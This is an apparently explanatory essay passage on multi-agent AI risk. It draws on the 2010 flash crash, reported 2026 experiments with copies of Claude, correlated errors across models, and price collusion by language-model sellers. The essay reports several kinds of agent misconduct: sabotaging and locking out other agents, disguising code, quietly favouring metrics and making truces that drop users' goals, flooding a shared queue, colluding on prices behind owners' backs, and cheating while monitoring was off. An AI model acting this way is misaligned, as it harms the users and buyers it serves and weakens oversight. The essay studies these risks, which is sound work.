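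### From trading programs to AI agents

Several features of the crash would carry over to AI agents. The trading programs had separate owners who could not inspect each other's rules, they reacted faster than people could intervene, and they were connected only through prices and orders. Agents that share a code repository or a marketplace are connected in a similar way. If several agents rerun their jobs whenever a server is slow, their retries can keep it slow even if nobody intends harm and no code is faulty.

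The composition of the population should matter too. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the risk of another crash depended on the ratio of fast traders who use up standing orders to slower investors who trade on what they think a company is worth. By analogy, a marketplace might be stable with a few AI agents among many human shoppers but become unstable as the proportion of agents rises, though nobody can infer the threshold from a futures market.

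The trading programs of 2010 are a less reliable guide to how AI agents would behave. They mostly followed rules that people had written, whereas an agent built on a language model can interpret an unfamiliar situation. It might recognise that a one-cent share price is absurd and buy, or ask its principal what to do. Or it might work out the price at which a circuit breaker will halt trading, and rush to sell before then. If many agents run on the same model, they could also all misread an event in the same way, a risk that was smaller in 2010 because trading firms used different programs.

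The largest difference is that an exchange has an operator, which can identify the account behind each order, halt all trading at once, and cancel trades afterwards, as exchanges did with many of the most extreme ones in 2010. The open internet has no such operator, and nobody can recall an email that an agent has sent or a file that strangers have copied. It also has no single measure, like a price, that would show when to halt activity. Circuit breakers proposed for markets built for AI agents would avoid part of this difficulty, because those markets would have operators.

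Financial authorities have begun to consider AI agents as traders. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the British financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and amplify a shock by selling together. It also warned that a sufficiently autonomous model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, or might collude with other models without its owner's knowledge. These warnings were about what more advanced systems might do, but the 2010 programs caused a crash without learning that stress was profitable. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring the use of AI in finance.

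## Anthropic's 2026 experiments: agents sharing code, computers and information

The trading programs of 2010 could do little except place and cancel orders. Agents built on language models can also rewrite one another's files, send messages and shut down each other's programs. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes experiments on what groups of agents do with these abilities. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published it on 13 August 2026. Every agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude. The oldest versions were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the newer ones were Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which was Anthropic's most capable model when it was released in June.

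### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the experiment on conflict, three copies of a model each had their own computer and access to a fourth, which ran server software written in Python. Anthropic instructed each copy to move the software to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). At the start, none of the copies had any information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each episode for up to four hours.

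The set-up resembles the case of Alice's and Bob's agents, but these agents also had administrator rights on the shared computer, so they could do much more than undo each other's edits.

All the models soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Agents stopped each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised their own code so that the others would not remove it. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter in some other way, and the rest reached no resolution.

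With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Before some of the Mythos truces, one agent locked the others out and later let them back in, so Anthropic does not say its most capable models behaved strictly better. These models could also take forceful action sooner.

A truce can still leave the users badly served. In the better cases, the agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict in writing and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to compare how well the software performed in each language, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The Rust agent had proposed measures it expected Rust to win on, and in its reasoning it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*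 (2026), a commentary on the experiments, points out that two of the three users lost what they had asked for because of an agreement they had no part in. If the users were colleagues, they might well have accepted a fair contest, but would presumably have wanted a say in it. Anthropic does not report how many truces were of each kind.

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 had assessed the model's behaviour mainly by testing it on its own. It rated the model about level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, and warned that it occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. A reader could have guessed from this that the model might do something drastic when another agent got in its way, but could not have predicted the 98% or the contests. This is some evidence for the weak claim about isolated testing, although in one respect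 the group did better than its members' record suggested.

Some outsiders were unsurprised by the result, including Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock. He said in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* that with competing objectives, conflict "is a foreseeable outcome". That is fair, but it doesn't explain why models in the same situation ended the conflict so differently. It does give a reason not to treat the results as accident rates, because the researchers chose the contradictory instructions and granted the administrator rights. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that this combination is rare in normal use. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details.

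### Building a game and searching for bugs

Miscoordination was the main problem when agents had a common goal. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Each agent had its own computer, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. The games were all bad. They ran too fast for people and had incomprehensible interfaces.

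Programmers who share a repository usually propose each change as a "pull request", which somebody merges into the main version or rejects. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. The changes often conflicted with each other, and the agents then abandoned them. The proportion merged fell steeply as the groups grew.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes and also did a lot of work on files that other agents had written. This partly supports Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will fade as agents improve. However, Mythos Preview collaborated less than Sonnet 5 despite belonging to a more capable line of models. Keeping to separate files might be a sensible policy for agents of different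 companies, but it can't settle a dispute like the one over Alice's safety check, where both agents have a reason to edit the same lines.

Anthropic tried three ways of organising the groups: letting the agents form teams, prescribing the teams' roles, and naming one agent as chief executive. The choice made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* notes that the chief executive had no power to cancel work or control a budget, so this is weak evidence against hierarchy.

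Groups did much better on a job that was easy to divide. Forty-five agents running Mythos Preview used a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. They found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws while processing 6.5 million tokens. The group therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with three for the separate agents, but roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the core code that the separate agents were restricted to. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable. Both searches found only 12 of the same flaws, so a defender would gain from running both.

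### Overusing a queue and an energy reserve

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent gained by asking more often, as the two companies' agents did at the slow database. The figures show a great deal of wasted traffic, but not how much useful work the agents lost, because Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted from an orderly queue. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on their instructions and the model's willingness to collaborate. If somebody runs the queue, limiting requests per agent would be simpler and wouldn't need the agents' consent.

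A shared resource can also run down slowly. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) simulated four households that generate electricity by day, need more at night and share a reserve. In each run, four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) managed one household each. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own household supplied and a note that heavy use of the reserve could leave the group with less later, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents could not exchange messages or see each other's past withdrawals.

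If the reserve holds *S* kilowatt-hours (kWh) and has room for *K*, it refills each day by

*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*),

where *r* sets the speed. It refills fastest when it is half full. In the harshest of the four main conditions, *K* was 60 and *r* was 0.611, so a half-full reserve gained 9.2 kWh a day. The households together wanted 11 kWh a night. If they take all of it, the reserve shrinks and then refills more slowly: at 15 kWh it gains only 6.9. To hold it steady at half full, each household would have needed to take roughly 2.3 kWh instead of 2.75, for instance by switching off appliances it could do without.

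When the reserve could refill as fast as the households wanted to draw on it, all three models kept it at a healthy level. In the harshest condition, the models effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs of 24 rounds each. More than 90% of the resulting shortage came in the second half of the runs and fell on the four agents that had caused it.

The agents' self-interest alone does not explain this. The researchers calculated what four selfish but competent planners would do, and found that they would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the models did. The models acted like impatient planners, although the results would also fit a poor grasp of how the reserve refills. The calculation considers only simple, constant strategies, but if it is roughly right, this case differs from the prisoner's dilemma,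 because an agent that served its own household better over the long run would also have served the group.

Greater reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46% to 10% but did not help GPT or Grok. Two of the three models were small and cheap, and the study did not test larger models from the same families.

The result agrees with *GovSim* (2024), the benchmark with the fishing lake and the common pasture. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also identify the point at which overuse begins and check whether the agents could have avoided it. Neither study used agents with real owners, who might have noticed the shortage and intervened.

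### Facts that one agent has, and facts that are false

Anthropic also tested how well groups use information, with a design psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents discussed a decision, such as which candidate to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. The facts given to all four agents favoured the worse of two options. Individual agents also had facts that the others lacked, and these facts together showed which option was better.

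Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could reason from the evidence when they had it. Either the agents with the decisive facts did not press them, or the other agents gave those facts too little weight. Groups of people often fail in the same way. Agents with different principals could do worse still, because some of them might gain from withholding facts, whereas all four agents here were meant to find the best answer.

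Agents can also make the opposite mistake of trusting reports too much. In a second experiment, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better.

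The scouts were scripts, so the experiment tested one agent's judgement more than the behaviour of a population. The task was also easier because only one scout lied. Anthropic's ideal listener identifies a false report because two other scouts contradict it, and this method would fail if two of the four scouts told the same lie.

Anthropic observes that simply making agents more suspicious would not help, because they would catch more liars but also dismiss a lone colleague who has the decisive fact. People deal with this problem partly through reputations and courts, which let them trust some sources more than others.

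### Correlated failure

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices even when they have many options. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created branches (separate lines of work in the repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two projects, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

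Identical branch names are mostly a nuisance, but agents' tendency to make the same choice becomes dangerous when that choice is a mistake, because many agents then fail at once. This is called correlated failure, and it can come from a shared model, tool or source of information.

The effect on a large population is easy to calculate. Suppose each of *N* agents fails on a given day with probability *p*. Score an agent 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, and the variance of its score is *p*(1 − *p*). If the agents fail independently, the variances simply add up to *Np*(1 − *p*). If every two agents' failures have correlation *r*, each agent's link with each of the other *N* − 1 agents adds a further *rp*(1 − *p*). The variance of the number of failures is then

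*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

With 1,000 agents and a failure probability *p* of 1%, the average is 10 failures a day whatever the correlation *r*. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from that average, is about 3 if *r* is 0 and about 32 if *r* is 0.1. Testing one agent can estimate *p* but gives no information about *r*.

The formula does not show how failures are spread across days. A correlation of about 0.1 could mean that no agent fails on ten days out of eleven and about 110 fail on the eleventh. It could also mean that nine agents fail on an ordinary day and all 1,000 fail together about once in a thousand days. An operator could probably plan for the first pattern, but might run a system with the second for two years without discovering it.

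Adding agents reduces the variance in the share that fail, but only down to a floor. That variance is *p*(1 − *p*)[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*], which approaches *p*(1 − *p*)*r* as *N* grows. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of floor for trading agents and shows that similarity can help as well as harm. In its simulated market, prices tracked an asset's true value better as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when the researchers gave every agent the same false commentary, which put the asset's worth at 25–30% below the displayed value, pricing errors grew with the models' share of the market, to between five and seven times the level without them.

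### How similar different models' errors are

Agents with different owners will often run on different models, so the correlation between models matters more here than the correlation between copies. Researchers have measured it by giving many models the same questions:

- Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity as well as from their answers.
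- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence bears on another, for example whether it follows from it.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

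| Study | Same model or family | Different models or families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, November 2026 | 0.36 (family, internal activity) | 0.26 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error*, November 2026 | 0.91 (model) | 0.59 |
| Kohli, May 2026 | not measured separately | 0.39 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, May 2026 | not measured | 0.77 |

Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Kohli calculates the equivalent number of independent votes by dividing the number of models, *N*, by 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation. The formula for failures uses the same factor. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models.

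The figures 0.39 and 0.77 come from studies that gave every model the same question, so they are a better guide to cases where many agents face the same event, such as a sudden fall in prices or a misleading page that they all read. Agents in real use mostly do different jobs at different times, and their failures on an ordinary day may be almost independent. Putting either figure straight into the formula for 1,000 agents would therefore be a mistake.

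More capable models may be more likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more on the questions they got wrong. Ross and colleagues similarly found that more capable models made more similar trading decisions, even after accounting for their common response to mispricing. Coming from the same company made no significant difference to how similarly two models behaved, but a test with only seven models could easily have missed an effect.

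Using different models seems to reduce shared errors less than one might hope. Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. By the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use, both would accept it 4.2% of the time if they came from the same family (a correlation of 0.36) and 3.3% if they came from different families (0.26). Choosing the second model from another family therefore removes less than a third of the excess over 1%. In their data, the benefit was about one percentage point with one method of reading the models and absent with another. A more accurate second model would usually help more than an unrelated one.

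A majority vote has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Some kinds of difference between models also predict shared errors better than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shorten their answers together, which picks up similarities in how the text is put together. Models that were further apart on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers. Differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared errors after controlling for this measure.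 Groups of five models chosen for this diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

At least one case occurred outside the laboratory, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Will Anderson argues that the attack shows how strongly misbehaviour can correlate between copies of a model. Once one copy misbehaves in some situation, others in that situation are likely to do the same. Anderson adds that agents could fail together without any contact if something in a web page they all read, or a repository they all worked in, triggered the misbehaviour. The incident is ambiguous, because the agents that found each other's messages had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. They also all belonged to one company, which had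 switched off its monitoring for the tests.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether uniformity is bad in general. They object to comparing decisions such as hiring and lending to agriculture, where a single crop can fail all at once. They doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes the same people more likely to lose out every time. Their argument concerns fairness to individuals more than sudden breakdowns, so it does not change the arithmetic above. Uniformity is also useful where agents only need to follow the same convention, as with the driving rules for emergency vehicles.

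### From copies of Claude to agents with separate owners

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and instructions and won't all be Claude. But it still expects agents in the same situation to act much more alike than people would. Research on other models gives this some support. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models made far more uniform choices than people did when there was no reward for agreeing. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found extreme agreement at the start of a simulated freight market, but whether it lasted depended on the market's institutions. This simulation was closer to a real market than a fixed set of questions is, because prices, limited capacity and ratings all responded to the agents' choices.

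More variety among models would probably make simultaneous failures rarer, but it might make conflicts harder to end. Three copies of Mythos 5 negotiate the same way, so if one would accept a proposal, the others probably would too. An agent from another developer might ignore the proposal, or exploit an opponent that had stood down. Neither Anthropic's conflict experiment nor the energy study mixed models from different developers, so they provide no evidence either way.

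The experiments also left out the agents' principals. The conflict experiment used three contradictory instructions in place of three users, and in a pricing game, where the agents colluded, each seller's goal was to maximise its own profits. But no user could complain, withdraw an agent's access or telephone the other two. People often settle disputes in these ways, and might have ended many of the fights within minutes if they had noticed them in time.

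The evidence is also stronger for some results than for others. The conflict and hidden-profile results come from hundreds of episodes, while the 2.4 million requests come from a single run and the branch names from one early trial. Anthropic published the experiments as a blog post without code or a full paper, which makes them hard for others to check. However, the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate its own models' faults.

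Anthropic's results are more mixed than its conclusion that coordination does not emerge naturally from greater intelligence or from the alignment of individual agents. Newer models were better at spotting the liar, and Mythos 5 was far ahead in the hidden-profile groups and ended nearly all its conflicts by agreement. But Mythos 5 sometimes locked the other agents out before reaching an agreement, and some of its agreements left two users without the work they had asked for.

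## Agents that trade for people: price collusion and unequal deals

In the 2026 experiments where copies of Claude sabotaged each other's work, Anthropic also had three to eight agents play a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and buyers choose the cheapest. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and had the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent wrote in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

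Matching prices do not prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same if competition had pushed their prices down to cost. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how far above cost the prices were, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't report how many games it ran or which models played. The agreed minimum prices are much clearer evidence of collusion.

### Why high prices can last

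Suppose three sellers pay 10 for each unit, charge 20 and share 30 buyers equally. Each sells 10 units and earns 100 a round. A seller that drops its price to 19.99 wins all 30 buyers and earns almost 300 in that round. If the other two retaliate by selling at cost from then on, nobody earns anything afterwards.

The undercut pays only if the seller cares little about later rounds. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value now of earning 1 in the next round. It is below 1 if the seller is impatient or if the market might close. With *n* sellers, each earns 300/*n* a round at the high price, and the whole stream of profits is worth (300/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …), or 300/[*n*(1 − *δ*)]. Undercutting earns about 300 once. Keeping the price high is therefore at least as good if

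*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. It rises with the number of sellers because each one's share shrinks while the gain from undercutting stays the same. If *δ* is 0.9, each of eight sellers gains 375 by keeping the price at 20, which is more than the 300 from undercutting. With twelve sellers, each would gain only 250, so the high price would collapse.

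Software agents are rarely too impatient to collude. If agents set prices daily and their owners discount the future by 5% a year, *δ* is about 0.9999, and the formula would allow more than 7,000 sellers to collude. But the sellers also have to settle on a price and notice when somebody undercuts it. If the others need *k* rounds to react, the undercutter collects 300 each round until they do, and the condition becomes *δᵏ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With three sellers, a delay of five rounds raises the threshold for *δ* from 0.67 to 0.92, though a public listings board removes most of that delay.

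Under this condition, high prices can last, but they may not arise, because selling at cost is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the theory of repeated games describes which outcomes sellers could sustain, and that experiments are needed to find which ones a given kind of agent reaches.

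In at least one experiment, the number of sellers mattered far more than the formula suggests. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) simulated markets of two to five copies of a small DeepSeek model, running each market size ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. Two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion, three took 208 and four took 542. Five sellers never reached it. Anthropic's groups of up to eight needed only three rounds when they could talk privately, which suggests that communication offsets much of the effect of having more sellers, although the experiments also used different models.

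### From learning programs to language models

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested much simpler sellers. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that starts with no knowledge of the market and gradually favours the choices that have earned the most. Without communicating, the programs learned to set prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish a price cut by charging less for a while before returning to the high price, much as the theory describes.

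Other economists have questioned whether this was coordination. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites studies in which similar prices arose because the programs had not tried enough alternatives. Such programs also need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them, so they were unlikely to harm ordinary shoppers.

Language models need no training in a particular market to collude on prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and left notes for itself for the next round. The agents could not send messages or see the formula for demand. Garra (2026) describes this design and repeats part of it in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*.

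Fish and colleagues ran 21 games with each of two instructions. Both were to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned colluding or retaliating. One also included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices ended above the competitive level with both instructions. Without the reminder, prices were higher still and profits came close to what a monopolist would earn.

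The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers restarted finished games from an earlier point with the concern written into an agent's notes. Prices rose significantly. This is stronger evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the instructions but much weaker collusion. Prices finished above the competitive level in 76% of games without the reminder and 29% with it. A single sentence in the prompt and the choice of model can therefore both greatly affect how much agents collude.

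Some evidence comes from real businesses, though with older pricing software. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The stations had different owners, so this result further supports the weak claim about isolated testing.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a more open-ended case from February 2026 in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business run by Andon Labs. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked".

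### Sellers that use different models

Competing shops will often buy their agents from different suppliers. This might prevent collusion, since a different model is harder for an agent to predict than a copy of itself. Lee tested this with the cheapest current models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Four sellers offered similar but not identical products for 200 rounds without communicating, and Lee repeated each combination of models 20 times.

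The competitive price was 1.33 and the most profitable common price was 2.05. In the table, 0% means sellers earned competitive profits and 100% means they earned as much as a monopolist would.

| Sellers | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
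| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned so little because their prices drifted far above the profitable level and buyers left. Customers paid more than an effective cartel would have charged, though this wasn't collusion in any useful sense. Sellers in some Gemini markets made a similar mistake. In 4 of the 20 runs, all the sellers stayed at 3.00, the price they happened to open with, and each earned less than half of its competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

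Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Sellers captured 31% of the possible gain across the mixed markets, compared with 40% in single-model markets, and chance could easily explain the difference. The market with one seller of each kind looks much more competitive, but that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures Lee tested, so I wouldn't rely on it.

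In the mixed markets, the sellers that raised prices did not gain the most. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and tended to settle highest. DeepSeek and Claude sellers settled a few cents lower and took more of the customers. DeepSeek sellers made the most profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, and this order held in every pairing.

Lee's sellers also rarely retaliated once prices had settled. After round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their own prices in response to 22% of new undercuts, and Claude sellers did so in response to 18%. High prices seem to have lasted mostly because few sellers tried undercutting, rather than because undercutting would have been unprofitable.

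A more determined competitor might therefore force prices down in such a market. Bichler and colleagues had a language model compete with a learning program that could see the model's prices. The program kept its price just below the model's and earned 71% of the profits over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the model stopped charging its high price, and both sellers' prices fell sharply.

Bichler and colleagues also found that the way a company sets up its agent can affect whether prices stay high. In a market where the cheapest seller takes every sale, as in Anthropic's game, agents kept prices high when they chose a price every round and had a full record of both sellers' prices. Agents that worked from summaries of their own results, and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. In a related market, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the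 history had the largest effects, although each of those tests had only five runs.

An audit of the model and its instructions would miss these differences. A marketplace might try to exploit them by hiding prices from sellers' agents, but buyers have to see the prices, and a seller could send an agent that poses as a buyer.

### Rules imposed on the market

Two experiments in 2026 compared penalties for collusion with a written prohibition. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues proposed controlling agents through outside rules in *Institutional AI* and tested the idea in a companion study. In that study, AI agents acting as two firms chose how much of two goods to produce. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply, and collusion meant dividing the market so that each firm dominated one good. Three of the six pairings used models from different developers.

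A monitoring program checked output for signs of such a division. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and in rare cases a suspension. The agents received notices about their status and could earn back good standing. In a separate condition, the agents had only a written rule against collusion in their prompts.

Garra instead deducted a penalty from the agents' profits without telling them why. The penalty grew with the amount and duration of overcharging. Another condition added a third seller that chose prices at random around the old competitive level.

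| Study and measure | No rule | Written ban or warning | Penalties | Extra seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierucci and colleagues: runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% | not tested |
| Garra: position of the price between competitive (0%) and monopoly (100%) | 57% | 24% | 8% | −37% |

The written ban made little difference in the production game, and with one model, GPT-5 Mini, collusion was worse under the ban than without it. Garra's warning helped more, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. Garra tested a single model with only seven runs per condition, while Pierucci and colleagues ran 90.

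Penalties deter collusion by making it unprofitable, so they can work even if the selling agents don't care about customers or the law. If collusion earns a seller Δ*π* more per round, and the market detects it with probability *p* and then imposes a loss of *S*, collusion stops being profitable when *pS* ≥ Δ*π*. For example, if a seller gains 100 a round from collusion and has a 20% chance of being detected, the penalty must be at least 500.

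The 5.6% is probably too optimistic for a real market. The monitoring program fined firms partly for specialisation and market concentration, and the researchers used the same two quantities to judge whether firms had colluded. Firms that learned to collude in some other way would have escaped both the program and the researchers' test. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. Both experiments also set their limits by calculating the competitive outcome from known costs and demand, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

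*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) draws further measures from those used against human cartels. One is leniency for a cartel member who reports the others, which could work on an agent that values its principal's profits. But someone still has to work out which agent was responsible, and an agent expelled from the market may return under a different identity.

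### The law looks for an agreement

Competition law generally requires an agreement among sellers before it treats high prices as collusion. Anthropic's agents with a private channel wrote down the minimum prices, which a prosecutor could use as evidence of an agreement. The agents that only watched the listings board left no such evidence. A shop may normally look at a competitor's price and match it, and presumably its software may too.

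Companies that delegate pricing may not know that an understanding exists. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* notes that it may be impossible to attribute intent in the traditional sense to an agent, and hard to distinguish a spoken agreement from an unspoken one. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their results because of its legal meaning.

Recent legal action has focused on competitors that share software. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose program recommended rents to competing landlords, alleging that the program relied on their confidential data. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Neither the argument in the RealPage case nor the California law clearly applies to two shops whose separate agents read each other's public prices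 and settle on a high price.

The law could test for conduct instead of agreement, but Lee points out that the seller that leads prices upwards may profit the least. A rule aimed at the leader could then punish that seller and miss those that gained more. A rule based on the price itself would avoid this problem, but a court would need to know what the competitive price was.

### Whether collusion is a fault of the agents

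Collusion might be a fault in each agent or a result of their interaction. Pierucci and colleagues take the second view in *Institutional AI*. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) separate risks that arise between one agent and its tools from risks that arise between agents. To test whether a harmful pattern comes from interaction, they suggest changing the conditions, such as what the agents can see, and checking whether the pattern changes too.

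By that standard, silent price matching is a property of the population, because it appears or disappears with the number of sellers, the models they use and whether they see each other's prices. The explicit price floors, however, can be tested for in a single agent. A human sales manager who proposed price fixing to a rival would be breaking the law in many countries, and a well-behaved agent should refuse to do so on a company's behalf. A tester could check whether an agent refuses by pairing it with a scripted rival that offers a deal. So the most blatant collusion in Anthropic's game might be the easiest to train away, which would leave the silent kind.

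### Magentic Marketplace: agents that choose among offers

Agents can also act for buyers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask their agents about prices and services, receive offers and pay.

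The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price. They set the value at twice the average price of the items, or at zero if anything the customer had asked for was missing. For example, a customer who pays $12 for a meal that usually costs $15 gains $18, but she loses $12 if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating she wanted.

The agents often served their customers well. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With ordinary keyword search, agents using the leading commercial models still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right items and ignores the other requirements. The agents could ask about details missing from the listings, which many people wouldn't do for a $12 meal.

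Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be able to do better than this. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted many more as the list grew, but did not do better as a result.

Agents also tended to accept the first offer. In tests with three offers, they chose the first between 60% and 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the earlier walking boots example, a shop that offered £115 at once might well beat one that offered £95 a few seconds later.

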